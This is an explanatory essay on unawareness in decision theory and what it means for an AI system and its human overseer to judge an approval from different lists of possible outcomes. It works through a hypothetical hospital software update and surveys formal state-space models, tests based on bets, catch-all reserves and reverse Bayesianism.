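# Aggregating judgments when overseers and AI systems are unaware of different possibilities

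## What it means for an overseer or an AI system to miss a possibility

In decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine in a choice, unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all. It differs from uncertainty, because someone who is unsure whether it will rain has thought about rain, while someone who is unaware of a possibility has no opinion about it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Computer scientists and economists have modelled it formally since the 1980s, and philosophers joined them later.

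Missed possibilities matter for the supervision of AI systems because supervision often works by approval. The system proposes an action, and the overseer, a person or group, allows or forbids it based on what the overseer thinks could happen. If the system considers an outcome the overseer has never thought of, or leaves out something obvious to the overseer, the two are judging slightly different proposals, and it may be unclear what the overseer has approved.

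### One update, two lists of outcomes

In a hypothetical example, an AI system that looks after a hospital's computers asks for permission to install an update to the patient records software tonight. The overseer thinks of two possible outcomes. Either the update works and the records are correct and available, or it causes an outage and nobody can open them for some hours. She gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. On a scale where keeping the current software is worth 0, a working update is worth 10 to her and an outage −20.

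| | Works (0.8) | Outage (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install tonight | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Keep the old system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.8 and the 0.2 are credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Her state space is the set of possibilities to which she assigns credences. These possibilities exclude one another and, as far as she can tell, leave nothing out, so her credences in them must add up to 1. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the usual betting argument for this in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They treat a credence as the share of a stake that a person would pay for a bet on the proposition. Someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.3 in the two outcomes would pay $1.10 for a pair of $1 bets, one on each outcome. Exactly one of the bets would win, so that person would lose 10 cents whichever outcome occurred.

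An action's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by the credence in that outcome. For installing, that is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4. This is greater than 0, so she approves.

The values measure only relative distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains them using a lottery. If a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the traveller's scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, whether the ends are numbered 0 and 1 or 1 and 5. On the overseer's scale, the old system is two thirds of the way up from an outage to a working update. So she will install the update if she thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of working, which she does.

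Her reasoning is internally consistent, since her credences add up and she picks the action she judges better. But Steele and Stefánsson object that standard decision theory takes the list of possibilities as given and gives no guidance to someone whose list is too short.

The overseer's list leaves out a third outcome, wrong records, which the AI system includes in its calculations. In this outcome the records are available but mixed up, so a nurse may find one patient's allergies under another patient's name. Its value is −100. If the overseer gave it a credence of only 0.04, and let the other two outcomes share the remaining 0.96 in their old proportion, the expected value of installing would fall from 4 to just below 0.

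She in turn knows that the wards use printed records when the software is down, and that these records may be missing tonight. The AI system's calculations leave this out. An outage would be mild with the printed records but severe without them, and her −20 covers both cases together.

| If the update goes in | Overseer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Records correct and available | considers it | considers it |
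| Outage, paper backup at hand | considers it | only as "outage" |
| Outage, paper backup missing | considers it | only as "outage" |
| Records available but mixed up | has not thought of it | considers it |

Steele and Stefánsson define someone as aware of a possibility in a given decision if she could factor it into that decision as things stand, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The set of possibilities she can take into account at a given time is her awareness context. Under this definition, an AI system is aware of an outcome if the computation that produces its recommendation can take that outcome into account, so we can call the system aware or unaware without first settling what goes on in its "mind". The AI system's awareness context may not be wider than its overseer's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* starts from the concern that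 AI agents with limited resources may fail to conceive of relevant hypotheses, and may commit themselves to a plan before those hypotheses occur to them.

### Unlikely, ruled out, unknown, forgotten

The everyday meaning of "aware" differs from the technical one. Schipper (2014) points out in *Awareness* that "I was aware of the red traffic light" just means that the driver knew about it. In the technical sense, awareness has no degrees, and anyone who is aware of a claim is also aware of its denial. For example, someone who can think that the records might be mixed up can also think that they might not be.

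Giving a possibility a low credence is therefore different from being unaware of it. An overseer who has thought of wrong records and gives the outcome a credence of 0.001 has a term of −0.1 in her sum. The term is too small to change tonight's decision, but she can raise her credence when a technician mentions that two patients share an identification number. An overseer who hasn't thought of wrong records has no term for them in her sum, and so no credence to raise.

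Zero credence is harder to tell apart from unawareness, because a term of zero also adds nothing. An overseer who has ruled out wrong records and one who has never thought of them both arrive at 4, and both approve. They differ in their other beliefs. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, observes that nobody can give zero probability to both an event and its negation, whereas a person who is unaware of one is always unaware of the other. The overseer who has ruled out wrong records is certain that the records will not be mixed up, and she should be willing to bet on that at any odds. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, adds that an unaware person assigns the event no probability at all, not even zero.

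Li is rightly cautious about using bets to test for unawareness. Offering someone a bet on mixed-up records brings up that possibility, which ends the unawareness the bet was supposed to detect. A bet that doesn't mention mixed-up records may not separate the two overseers. Li imagines an urn with red, black and white balls and a man, Alex, who does not know that there could be red ones. He cannot bet on "not red", but he will bet on "black or white", just as he would if he had considered red and dismissed it. Similarly, both overseers would bet that the update will either work or cause an outage. Someone reading the hospital's file of approvals could not tell from a bare "yes" which kind of overseer had signed it.

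Li does find a difference in behaviour over time. Learning a fact rules states in or out but otherwise leaves the relative likelihoods of events unchanged. Becoming aware of a new possibility can reveal a connection with familiar events that the person could not have seen before, which may change the relative likelihoods of those events.

People most often confuse unawareness with ignorance of a fact, and models of AI oversight have mostly dealt with ignorance. Schipper separates the two by extending an old distinction in economics. Under risk, a person can list the relevant contingencies and assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, she can list them but has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, her list is incomplete.

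A warehouse example in Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, contrasts with the hospital case. A robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator cannot see. She considers two possibilities: the retrieval is safe, with an average payoff of 430, or hazardous, with an average payoff of −840. She puts the probability of hazard at 0.30, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Because this is positive, she lets the robot go ahead, and it carries out the dangerous retrieval.

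The operator does not know whether the retrieval is hazardous, but she is aware that it could be. Tong gives the operator and the robot the same list of possibilities and the same starting probabilities. She does not need to know what a shelf bracket is, because "hazardous" is already on her list. If she learned to read the robot's request for oversight as a warning, she would stop the retrieval.

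Suppose the hospital's AI system warns the overseer only that something may be wrong with this update. She can respond only by moving credence from "works" to "outage", and she will refuse the update once her credence in "outage" passes one third. But she will be guarding against the wrong problem, and she may well approve the update tomorrow night, with extra staff on hand to restart the servers.

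Forgetting, in which an awareness context shrinks, is one way to enter the state of unawareness. Suppose the overseer dealt with a case of mixed-up records ten years ago but does not think of that possibility tonight. On Steele and Stefánsson's definition, she is unaware of it. A stricter usage applies "unaware" only to people who lack the relevant concept, as early industrialists lacked the concept of a global greenhouse effect. The broader usage seems better for studying approvals, because an outcome the overseer could have thought of but did not had no more influence on her decision than one she could not have thought of.

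Steele and Stefánsson nonetheless model only growth in awareness, mainly for simplicity. They concede that some loss of awareness is a kind of learning. For example, a person who finds out that homeopathy has no physical effect may sensibly stop listing it among the physical treatments for an illness.

### Refinement and expansion

Awareness growth occurs when someone considers a possibility for the first time, and it takes two basic forms, refinement and expansion. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate them in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* with a trip to the cinema. The filmgoer does not know what is showing, but expects a thriller or a comedy in French or German, which makes four possibilities. In refinement, it occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult to follow, so each of the four splits in two. In expansion, it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, a genre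 missing from what she had thought was a complete list. This adds a French drama and a German drama to the original four possibilities.

They also distinguish refinement from expansion formally, by the length of the description each possibility needs. Refinement makes some descriptions longer ("French thriller" becomes "French thriller in easy language"), while expansion adds possibilities without lengthening any description.

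The hospital example includes both a refinement and an expansion. If someone tells the AI system's operators about the paper backup and they add it to the system's model, that is a refinement, because "outage" splits into "outage with the backup" and "outage without the backup". "Works" could be split in the same way, but this would make no difference here, and a refinement need not split every possibility. If someone tells the overseer about wrong records, that is an expansion, because records that are available but mixed up count neither as a working update nor as an outage.

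The classification depends on how she had divided the possibilities. If by "works" she had meant only that the system is up and running, "works" would already have included cases with wrong records, and the discovery would be a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point with a case from Australia in the 1920s, where a conservationist wonders whether to release a moth that eats an invasive cactus, and has not considered that the moth might itself become a pest. The thought refines the conservationist's possibilities if she had never considered pests at all, but expands them if she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless.

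Expansion and refinement call for different revisions. In an expansion, the old credences already add up to 1, so at least one of them has to fall if the new possibility is to get any credence. After a refinement, she could keep her credence of 0.8 in "works", but would have to revise the value of 10 that she had attached to it.

### Who misses what

The awareness of two parties can differ in three ways. The AI system's list may contain everything on the overseer's list and more, the reverse may hold, or each list may contain something the other lacks, as in the hospital example.

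When one party's list of possibilities contains the other's, the party with the longer list can reconstruct the other's view. An AI system whose model covered both wrong records and the paper backup could reproduce the overseer's calculation and identify what it leaves out, but she could not do the same for the system's. When each list includes something the other lacks, neither party can fully reconstruct the other's view, and only a third person who has seen both lists can say what is missing from each.

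Schipper gives an example of crossed lists from the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the share price by $20, and knows that the buyer has not thought of it. The buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise the price by $20, and knows that the owner has not thought of it. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen. Both should be glad to trade at $100, and each will suppose that the other is indifferent. Their agreement on the price is no evidence that it is right. An AI system that recommends an update and an overseer who approves it can be in much the same position.

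An overseer or AI system can be unaware of consequences, acts, or links between acts and consequences, and Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* distinguishes the discovery of each. Links are easy to overlook. The overseer may know that records sometimes get mixed up, say when two patients share a name, but never have connected this with software updates. Karni and Vierø treat such a combination as one to which the person had so far given no weight, which makes being unaware of a link similar to giving it zero credence.

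Being unaware of an action causes harm differently from being unaware of an outcome. Piermont, an economist, studies decision makers who are unaware of some of their options. The conservationist is one, since she never thought of a targeted chemical, which might have done the job at less risk. Similarly, perhaps the hospital could try the update on a single ward first. An overseer who has not thought of this may correctly compare "install tonight" with "keep the old system" and still choose the second-best action, and she may never see a bad result that alerts her to the mistake. Steele and Stefánsson suspect that their model can handle missing options in the same way as missing outcomes, but they do not pursue the question.

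A missing distinction is the subtlest of these gaps, because the party who lacks it can still name the event and give it a number. If an AI system's model has no place for the paper backup, it is unclear which outages its figure for "outage" covers. Li separates two cases, using the example of a man who has never thought of earthquakes and accepts a bet on rain. He may mean the bet to hold whenever it rains, with or without an earthquake, in which case his unawareness only leaves out a detail. Or he may be assuming, without knowing it, that there is no earthquake. Similarly, if the AI system's figure comes from past outages, some with printouts at hand and some without, it is a rough average and may be good enough. If printouts were at hand every time, the figure reflects only outages with a backup and is too mild for tonight.

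These gaps also block the most natural way to combine two opinions, which is to average them. Averaging is the simplest form of pooling, the merging of several parties' credences into one set. It works outcome by outcome, so both parties need a credence for every outcome, but only the AI system has one for wrong records. Entering a zero for the overseer would halve the AI system's figure on the basis of an opinion she has never formed. Dropping the outcome and averaging the rest also fails, because the AI system's credences in "works" and "outage" add up to less than 1, while hers add up to exactly 1. Steele and Stefánsson note that the proposition with probability 1 depends on the awareness context, since it covers whatever possibilities that context contains. The overseer's 0.8 is a share of two outcomes and the AI system's figure for "works" is a share of three, so their average would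 not be a share of any single set of outcomes until the two have a common list.

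## How unawareness is modelled, and how one can suspect it in oneself

Combining two incomplete lists of possibilities requires a model in which a person can lack a possibility altogether. Economists had a standard model of knowledge, built on a single set of states, and some hoped to use it to represent unawareness too. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that it cannot do so under a few modest assumptions.

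### Why a single set of states leaves no room

In the standard model, a state is a complete description of one way things might be, and Ω is the set of all states. An event is a set of states. For example, "the records are mixed up" is the set of states in which they are. The event ¬E contains the states outside E. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. These are events too, so one can apply K and U to them. For example, KU(E) is the set of states in which she knows that she is unaware of E.

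In each state the person considers certain states possible, and she knows whatever is true in all of them. In the usual version of the model, anyone who does not know something also knows that she does not know it. This fits the warehouse operator, who knows that she cannot tell whether the retrieval is safe, but not someone who has never thought of the matter. Dekel and colleagues mention a person who has a house built without foreseeing that city rules might forbid the planned driveway. He does not know that the rules forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know.

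Several economists therefore dropped this property, hoping that the cases where it fails would represent unawareness. Dekel and colleagues use a story about Watson, Sherlock Holmes's companion, to show what goes wrong. A house has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at dogs. If the dog barks, Watson infers that a human came, and if the cat howls, he infers that a dog came. On a quiet night he infers nothing and considers all three states possible: a human came, a dog came, or nobody came. So he does not know that a human came. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because he considers possible the state in which the dog barked and he did know.

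This looks like unawareness of a human intruder. But Watson is in this condition in only one of the three states, the quiet one, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as "nobody came". By the same test, Watson is aware of the event "nobody came", since he never knows that it is true and always knows that he doesn't know it. He is therefore aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder, which makes no sense if he has never thought of one.

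The theorem shows that the problem is general. Dekel and colleagues leave unawareness undefined and require only that it satisfy three axioms. They then add necessitation, a common assumption about knowledge. Below, ⊆ means that every state in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, and ∅ is the empty set.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) |
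| KU introspection | Nobody knows that she is unaware of E in particular | KU(E) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) |
| Necessitation | Everyone knows whatever is true in every state | K(Ω) = Ω |

Let E be the event that the records are mixed up, and suppose that in some state the overseer is unaware of it.

1. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E), her own unawareness.
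2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, nobody ever knows U(E). So "she does not know U(E)" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
4. Putting the last two steps together, she does not know Ω. But by necessitation she knows Ω in every state.

This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which she is unaware of E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

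Giving up necessitation does not help much. Suppose instead that knowledge is monotonic, meaning that whenever E implies F, anyone who knows E also knows F. Every event implies Ω, so a person who does not know Ω knows nothing. An overseer who had never thought of mixed-up records would not even know that the hospital has computers. Dekel and colleagues also try a weaker assumption, that anyone aware of a claim knows simple truths about it, such as "if the records are mixed up, they are mixed up". Under that assumption, someone unaware of even one claim is unaware of every claim and knows nothing.

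Intuitively, the proof goes wrong at step 3. "The overseer does not know that she is unaware of mixed-up records" is true in every state. The standard model identifies a claim with the set of states in which it is true, so this claim is equivalent in the model to a trivial one such as "the update will work or it won't". But she knows the trivial claim and cannot even consider the one about mixed-up records. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own, when the person's should be less complete.

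Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem shows less than the title of its paper suggests. The proof imposes the axioms in every state, even those the analyst includes only because the person considers them possible. Similarly, an analyst modelling rational people who doubt each other's rationality has to include states in which people are irrational, but does not predict that anyone will be irrational. They build a three-state model in which the axioms on unawareness hold in the state that represents the actual situation, necessitation holds everywhere, and the person is still unaware of something.

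Fritz and Lederman then prove a new impossibility result that requires its axioms to hold only in the actual state. It assumes that anyone aware of a denial is aware of what it denies, and that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B. In a standard model, E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so someone aware of E is aware of Ω. Ω is the denial of the empty event, so she is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman avoid this result by rejecting the assumption about "and" for some important kinds of awareness. A single set of states can therefore still work, but only for someone who accepts that rejection.

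### Several state spaces, from poorer to richer

Most applied work gives up the single set of states instead. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use several separate state spaces, each with its own vocabulary. One space is richer than another if its vocabulary is fuller. A projection maps each state in a richer space to its counterpart in a poorer one by deleting whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

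The hospital example needs four spaces:

```
                 Full space
               (four states)
               /           \
   AI system's space     Overseer's space
    (three states)        (three states)
               \           /
                Shared space
                (two states)
```

Each row of the following table starts with a state from the full space and gives its projections into the poorer ones.

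| Full space | AI system's space | Overseer's space | Shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available, correct | Available, correct | Available | Available |
| Available, mixed up | Available, mixed up | Available | Available |
| Outage, backup at hand | Outage | Outage, backup at hand | Outage |
| Outage, backup missing | Outage | Outage, backup missing | Outage |

In the drawing, the overseer's "works" has to be replaced by the broader "available", because every state must have a counterpart in her space and deleting the mix-up from "available, mixed up" leaves "available". With this change, discovering wrong records is a refinement rather than an expansion.

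At any state, the states a person considers possible all lie in a single space, which is never richer than the space that state belongs to. Heifetz and colleagues call this confinedness. If the full description of tonight is "available, mixed up", the overseer considers only states in her own space. None of those states specifies whether the records are mixed up, so she is unaware of the mix-up. Similarly, the AI system is unaware of the paper backup.

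The proof of the theorem fails in the new structure because a claim and its denial no longer cover every state. Some states lack the vocabulary for both. "She does not know that she is unaware of mixed-up records" is now true only in states whose vocabulary includes mixed-up records. To know that claim, she would need the vocabulary too. So her unawareness implies only that she lacks the vocabulary, which is no contradiction. Heifetz and colleagues can therefore keep all three axioms. People in their model may miss some facts, but they never believe anything false.

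The separate spaces are essential. If we combined all the states into a single set and changed nothing else, people would seem deluded, because they would consider possible only states other than the actual one. The 1998 theorem would then apply again.

Confinedness also limits how each party can represent the other. A state in the AI system's space describes what the overseer considers possible, but only in the AI system's vocabulary or a poorer one. The AI system can represent her as reasoning in the shared space, and so as unaware of mixed-up records. She cannot represent the AI system as having thought of them, because no state in her space or a poorer one includes them. Likewise, she can represent the AI system as unaware of the paper backup, but the AI system cannot represent her as aware of the backup. As Schipper explains with the example of the firm's sale, each party has a smaller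 model inside the analyst's, and each takes the other's model to be the poorest space.

So each underestimates the other. An AI system that predicts the overseer's verdict might assume she considers two outcomes, "available" and "outage", calculate 4 from her own figures and expect her to approve. Tonight it would be right. But if she phoned the wards, heard that the printouts were missing and refused, the system could not explain her refusal with its model.

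Heifetz and colleagues also use the structure to explain how the firm's owner and buyer can both expect to gain from their trade. This cannot happen in a standard model if the people in it never know anything false and it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade at the price. The buyer would refuse if the firm were worth less than the price, and the owner would refuse if it were worth more, so the firm must be worth exactly the price and neither can expect to gain.

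### One ordered set of possibilities

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, returns to a single set of partial descriptions, ordered by how specific they are. "Outage" and "outage, backup missing" both belong to the set, and the second refines the first. The model also specifies which possibilities a person is aware of at each possibility.

Roughly, someone is aware of an event if she can distinguish it from its denial starting from any possibility she is aware of. More exactly, if such a possibility leaves open whether the event holds, she must also be aware of the least specific refinements that settle it either way. For example, the overseer can refine "outage" into "backup at hand" or "backup missing", but she cannot refine "available" into "correct" or "mixed up".

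This approach handles false beliefs better. Heifetz and colleagues define being unaware of something as not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it. Suppose the overseer is wrongly sure that the printouts are on the wards. She doesn't know that they are there, because they aren't, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know, because she thinks she does. On that definition she is unaware of the printouts being there, even though she has been thinking about exactly that. Holliday has a similar case, an investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable. In Holliday's model such a person is aware but mistaken. The mistake may still come from unawareness of something else, such as a sophisticated kind of fraud or a night shift that shreds old printouts.

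Holliday avoids the 1998 theorem by weakening plausibility, the axiom that causes trouble with overconfident people. The model also doesn't assume that someone aware of "A and B" must be aware of both A and B, an assumption Fritz and Lederman questioned. In game theory, for example, every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so "Ann and Bob play a Nash equilibrium" is the same event as "they play a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium". Someone can be aware of that event without having heard of correlated equilibria.

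Either model will do for the hospital's two lists. Holliday's seems better when an overseer may be both unaware of some things and wrong about others, which is probably most of the time.

### Telling unawareness from zero credence by bets

These models define unawareness but do not show how an observer could detect it. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2009) reports that readers of this literature commonly suspect unawareness is only another name for zero probability, and answers them with a test based on choices.

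The test relies on null events. An event is null for someone if changing what she would receive in that event never changes her choices. Suppose she has considered that the records might be mixed up but gives this zero credence. Then "mixed up" is null for her, but "not mixed up" isn't, and she will willingly bet on it. Someone unaware that the records could be mixed up treats both events as null, so she places no value on a bet on either one.

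In Schipper's example, a buyer must choose between long contracts for a firm that may face a lawsuit. The hospital could face the same choice if the software's vendor offered three contracts that differ in a single clause.

| Contract | If the records get mixed up | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital bears the cost | No extra payment |
| B | Vendor bears the cost | No extra payment |
| C | Vendor bears the cost | Hospital pays the vendor a fee |

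An overseer who has ruled out mixed-up records is indifferent between A and B, but prefers B to C because she is sure she would have to pay the fee under C. An overseer who was certain of a mix-up would be indifferent between B and C, and would prefer either to A. Only an overseer who has never thought of a mix-up, and overlooks the clause, is indifferent among all three. No assignment of credences could produce that pattern, because, as Li points out, nobody can give zero both to an event and to its denial.

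This does not conflict with Li's urn, where Alex bets on "black or white" just as someone who had dismissed red would. For Alex, "black or white" is an ordinary bet on everything he can think of, while "not red" is a different bet because it uses a word he doesn't have.

However, Li's worry about the offer itself remains. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) includes the same caveat, that a buyer may read the fine print more carefully because there is a contract to sign, and so become aware of the lawsuit. A full set of tests would also require the person to become unaware again between choices. Schipper therefore prefers to read the theory as one party's beliefs about how another would choose. On that reading, the AI system could use the test to describe the overseer without offering her contracts. The test may be easier to run on the AI system itself, since its operators could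 restore it to its earlier state after each offer.

### Suspecting that the list is too short

KU introspection rules out knowing which possibility one has missed, but it still allows one to suspect that one has missed something. Dekel and colleagues themselves find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of. An overseer who has seen many updates go wrong may well think, "something will happen that I haven't thought of".

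Philosophers use "catch-all" for the proposition that something not on the list happens. For the overseer, it covers everything other than a working update or an outage. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson explains why the catch-all matters to orthodox Bayesians, who hold that credences should obey the probability axioms and change by conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning that something is true. On their view, the full space of possibilities covers everything that could be the case, so it cannot grow. Any possibility that someone newly thinks of must already have been in that space, as part of the catch-all. If the overseer had a catch-all, discovering the possibility of wrong records would split it, so even this discovery would count as a refinement.

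Reserving some credence for a catch-all is also one way to avoid giving new possibilities zero credence. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, points out that if the possibilities already on the list have all the credence, a new one can only receive zero. Conditionalisation can never raise a zero, whatever the evidence. Physicists who had divided all their credence among the theories known before Einstein would have had to give general relativity zero and keep it there.

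But how much probability should the catch-all get? Salmon, a philosopher of science whom de Canson quotes, called this probability utterly intractable. Other hypotheses have some content on which to base a number, whereas the catch-all is only the claim that the others are false. Romanovskiy argues that the catch-all's likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, is just as problematic. Suppose that a trial run of the update goes smoothly. That is less likely if an outage is coming, so it counts against an outage. But how likely a smooth trial is if something unthought-of is coming depends entirely on what that something is.

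Philosophers disagree about whether to include a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson, who tie credences to the current awareness context, do without one. Wenmackers and Romeijn include one but leave its credence indefinite. Romanovskiy prefers this to other ways of including a catch-all, but denies that one is always required. De Canson defends orthodoxy, arguing that the difficulty of assigning the catch-all a credence is no reason to reject it, and that awareness growth is just a growing ability to tell possibilities apart.

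An overseer who has to decide tonight can leave open whether the list is complete, but she still has to judge whether it is complete enough to act on. If the list is complete, installing is worth 4. She doesn't need an exact credence that something is missing, but she needs some idea of whether that credence is large enough to change her answer.

Economists have been more willing to quantify unawareness. Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, derive from a person's choices how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence and how good or bad she expects it to be. The second is strange because it is a value for something that she cannot imagine and that may not exist, but people seem to choose as if they had one. Climate economists have also taken an interest. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A Representation Result for Choice under Conscious Unawareness*, characterise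 a separate aversion to ignorance in people who know that they may be unaware of something.

Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, illustrates the 2017 theory with a vaccination decision. The two actions are to get the vaccine or not, and the two known consequences are healthy and sick. A third consequence, "none of the above", stands for the unknown. A state specifies what each action would lead to, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and in only four do both actions lead to known consequences. The 2017 theory gives "none of the above" the same value whichever action leads to it.

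Vierø thinks this is a mistake. People may expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare. Some feared unknown side effects from COVID-19 vaccines, while the main use of the drug in Viagra came from a side effect nobody had anticipated. If the person in the vaccination example distinguishes a good unknown from a bad one, there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. An outsider can check whether something not on the list happened, but not whether it was the kind of surprise the person had in mind.

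### Estimating surprises from past ones

Experience gives people some idea of how often surprises happen, so someone who has often been surprised by past updates has reason to expect more surprises, without knowing what they will be. Vierø notes that Grant and Quiggin have given logical foundations for this kind of inductive reasoning, in which players in a game conclude that there may be parts of it they are unaware of.

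The Good–Turing estimate is a statistical rule for a similar problem. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before as the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. Suppose the hospital has a log of 200 updates, and ten of them each had an outcome that appears nowhere else in the log. The estimated chance that the next update will have an outcome not yet in the log is then 10/200, or 0.05.

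This gives the overseer only a shaky basis for her reserve. It assumes that tonight's update is much like the earlier ones. It counts only the surprises that someone noticed, and mixed-up records are easy to miss. It also measures what would be new to the log, whereas she may be unaware of things the log already contains. A better record for her purpose would list, for each past approval, the outcomes the overseer had considered beforehand and what then happened. She also cannot tell from frequencies alone how bad the next surprise will be.

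### What a reserve does to the decision

Suppose she sets aside 0.05 for the catch-all and values it at −100, the same as wrong records. She splits the remaining 0.95 between the two known outcomes in their old ratio of four to one. (Under reverse Bayesianism, someone who discovers a new possibility must also preserve the ratios between the old ones.) "Works" gets 0.76 and "outage" gets 0.19, so installing is worth 0.76 × 10 + 0.19 × (−20) + 0.05 × (−100) = 7.6 − 3.8 − 5 = −1.2.

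The value of installing the update has dropped from 4 to −1.2, so she would now refuse it. This result is sensitive to both of her guesses. If a surprise is valued at −100, she would refuse with any reserve above about 0.038. With a reserve of 0.05, she would refuse only if surprises were on average worse than −76. If they were on average as bad as an outage, at −20, installing would still be worth 2.8.

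But she has given a reserve only to the update and has left the old system at exactly 0, as if it could not surprise anyone. It may have faults that nobody has found, or a security hole that the update would close. If surprises from the old system are also worth −100, then:

| Reserve for the update | Reserve for the old system | Install | Keep | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Install |
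| 0.05 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | Keep |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | −1.2 | −1.2 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.2 | −5 | Install |

A reserve of just 0.012 for the old system removes the case for refusing the update. If both options get the same reserve at the same value, installing always wins, because the surprises cancel out, leaving only the known outcomes to compare. So the overseer should ask how much more often the update would surprise her than the old system would, and how much worse those surprises would be. Vierø's objection to a single value for all unknowns matters in practice here, because the two systems may surprise her in different ways.

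The old system probably needs a smaller reserve after years of use, since many of its faults have had time to appear. This argument is weaker for outside threats that change, such as a new method of attack on old software. An overseer who keeps a reserve for every new proposal but none for the status quo will tend to refuse new proposals, however risky the status quo is.

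## Reverse Bayesianism, a rule for revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

Suppose a technician tells the overseer that the update might mix up patients' records. She must now assign a credence to this specific possibility instead of guessing at an unspecified one, and she must take that credence from "works", "outage" or both. The best-known rule for doing this is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø named and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013. It reduces both old credences by the same proportion, so "works" remains four times as likely as "outage".

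Reverse Bayesianism is named for its contrast with conditionalisation, which drops the states that a new fact rules out and scales up credences in the others in proportion. A reverse Bayesian scales down her credences in the old states in proportion to make room for new ones. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that conditionalising on the old states then restores her original credences. If the overseer assigns 0.05 to the new state "wrong records", her credence in "works" falls from 0.8 to 0.76 and in "outage" from 0.2 to 0.19. If the technician then checks the code and rules out wrong records, the overseer's credences return to 0.76/0.95 = 0.8 and 0.19/0.95 = 0.2.

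### States built from acts and consequences

Karni and Vierø build the list of states from the acts a person thinks she can choose and the consequences she thinks those acts can have, rather than taking the list as given. A state assigns one consequence to every act, so anyone who knew the state would know how each act would turn out. With m acts and n consequences, there are nᵐ states.

Suppose the hospital has two rival updates, A and B, and that each could either work or cause an outage. That makes 2² = 4 states.

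| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | works | outage | works | outage |
| Update B | works | works | outage | outage |

Discovering a third consequence, wrong records, raises the number of states to 3² = 9. The four old states are unchanged, and the other five are new.

| | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | wrong records | wrong records | works | outage | wrong records |
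| Update B | works | outage | wrong records | wrong records | wrong records |

If we instead discover a third act, update C, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two. For example, s1 becomes "all three work" and "A and B work but C causes an outage". In this model, a new consequence expands the state space and a new act refines it. Karni and Vierø's example of a new consequence is Columbus finding a new continent. He presumably considered drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered finding a continent he didn't know existed. Their example of a new act is the nuclear chain reaction, a new way of producing electricity and explosions, both of which people already knew about.

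A person may consider some of these states impossible, or null. Karni and Vierø call the full set the conceivable state space, and the states that are not null the feasible state space. In tonight's choice, the acts are "install" and "keep the old system", and the consequences are a working update, an outage, and the old service as before. That makes 3² = 9 conceivable states, but only two are feasible because the overseer is sure that keeping the old system would leave the service as before. When she hears about wrong records, the number of conceivable states rises to 4² = 16. If she thinks only the update could mix up the records, only one of the seven new states is feasible.

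It might then occur to her that the old system could mix up records too. This adds a link between an act and a consequence already on her lists, so some null states become feasible while the conceivable state space stays the same. Karni and Vierø illustrate such links with the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the disease but did not suspect that one contributed to the other.

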